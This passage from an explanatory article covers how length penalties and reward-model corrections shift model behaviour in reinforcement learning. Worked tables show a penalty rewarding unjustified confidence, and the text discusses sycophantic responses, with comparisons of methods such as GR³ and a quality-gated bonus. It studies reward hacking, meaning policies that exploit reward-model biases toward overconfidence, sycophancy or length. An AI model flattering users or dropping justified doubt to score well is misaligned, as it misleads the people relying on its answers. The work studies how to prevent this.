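They recommend optimizing against the reward model before and after correction, using best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and comparing the resulting answers. Developers should measure the change in true quality and in any other attribute the bias might shift to, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They recommend repeating the test with two or more unrelated starting models. Developers should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL weight but leaves every ranking the same, so ranking accuracy can't detect the change.

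A second theorem states that these measurements are sufficient to classify the outcome. This is less surprising than the first theorem, because the outcomes are defined by the same quantities. These quantities are hard to obtain because they require a measure of true quality, and developers use a reward model because they lack one. Developers can also check only the attributes they thought to list. The classification uses averages, so it would miss a correction that made half the answers too short and the other half too long.

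None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers surveyed had enough evidence to pass this test. Twelve had evidence that quality improved after optimization, but no measurements of the other attributes the test requires.

### One surface instead of separate curves

Reward depends on length, confidence and detail together, so the curve for any one of them depends on the values at which the other two were held. Suppose, for example, that an answer expressing doubt needs about 200 tokens, because it has to explain the doubt, while a fully confident one needs only 100.

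| Stated confidence | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus 1 point per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 200 | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 300 | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 100% | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| 100% | 300 | 1 | −2 |

The length penalty can make a policy's answers more confident as well as shorter. Before the penalty, a doubtful answer of 200 tokens and a confident one of 100 tokens tie for the highest reward. After it, the confident answer leads by one point. Although the penalty depends only on length, it therefore favors removing doubts, whether or not they were justified. A researcher who varied length but kept confidence at 50% would miss this effect. They would find that reward peaks at 200 tokens and would expect the penalty only to shorten answers somewhat.

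To find such a pattern, researchers have to vary the attributes together. Combining each of the seven lengths in the earlier protocol with each of three levels of confidence would take 21 versions of each answer.

Correlations in existing answers can suggest which attributes to cross, but they may not predict the side effects of a length penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. At about four characters per token, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would give these sycophantic responses an advantage of roughly 2.5 points. Yet in the training experiment, the penalty caused no significant change in sycophancy.

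### Length bonuses only for good answers

Recent work limits the harm by counting length only among answers that already score well on quality. The problem arises when reinforcement learning compares answers within a group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training encourages answers with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one.

Suppose three answers have quality rewards of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.34. Their average is 0.58, so the second answer has an advantage of +0.02. If the third answer earns a bonus of 0.12 for being short, the average rises to 0.62 and the second answer's advantage becomes −0.02. Training now discourages the second answer, although its quality is above average and its reward hasn't changed.

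Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often GR³, an existing method that multiplies rewards by a factor based on length, reverses the sign of an advantage. With finely graded quality rewards, it reversed 11.73% of advantages on average, compared with 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail. Length adjustments that work on math problems with checkable answers may therefore do more harm on open-ended tasks.

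The paper's own method calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to some of the positive ones. An answer with a positive advantage gets the bonus if it is shorter than the average for such answers. The bonus grows with the difference in length, up to a cap, and is larger when the good answers are close in quality. It never changes the sign of an advantage, and long answers of good quality keep their full advantage.

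The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over tests of instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing. GRLC is another method that adjusts the reward for length.

| Training | Average score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 |
| Quality-gated bonus | 32.3 | 2,845 |

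The gated bonus shortened answers by about a third and kept all of the average gain in quality. With a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, it kept 98% of the gain, while the other two methods kept about 70%. GR³ lowered that model's score on difficult requests from 60.2 to 50.0. Preventing sign reversals explains only part of the difference. When Weng and colleagues set every reversed advantage in GR³ to zero, GR³ kept 86.8% of the gain on Qwen3-4B, up from 75.5%.

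On Qwen3-4B, the instruction-following score fell from 29.2 before training to 26.9 with the quality reward alone and 26.0 with the gated bonus. Higher creative writing scores offset these losses in the average.

A quality gate also depends on how well it measures quality. The main experiments used the same Skywork reward model as the length-penalty experiment, and that model strongly penalizes expressions of doubt. A short, overconfident answer could therefore pass the gate and receive the bonus for brevity. The published evaluations don't measure confidence, so whether this happens is still unknown.
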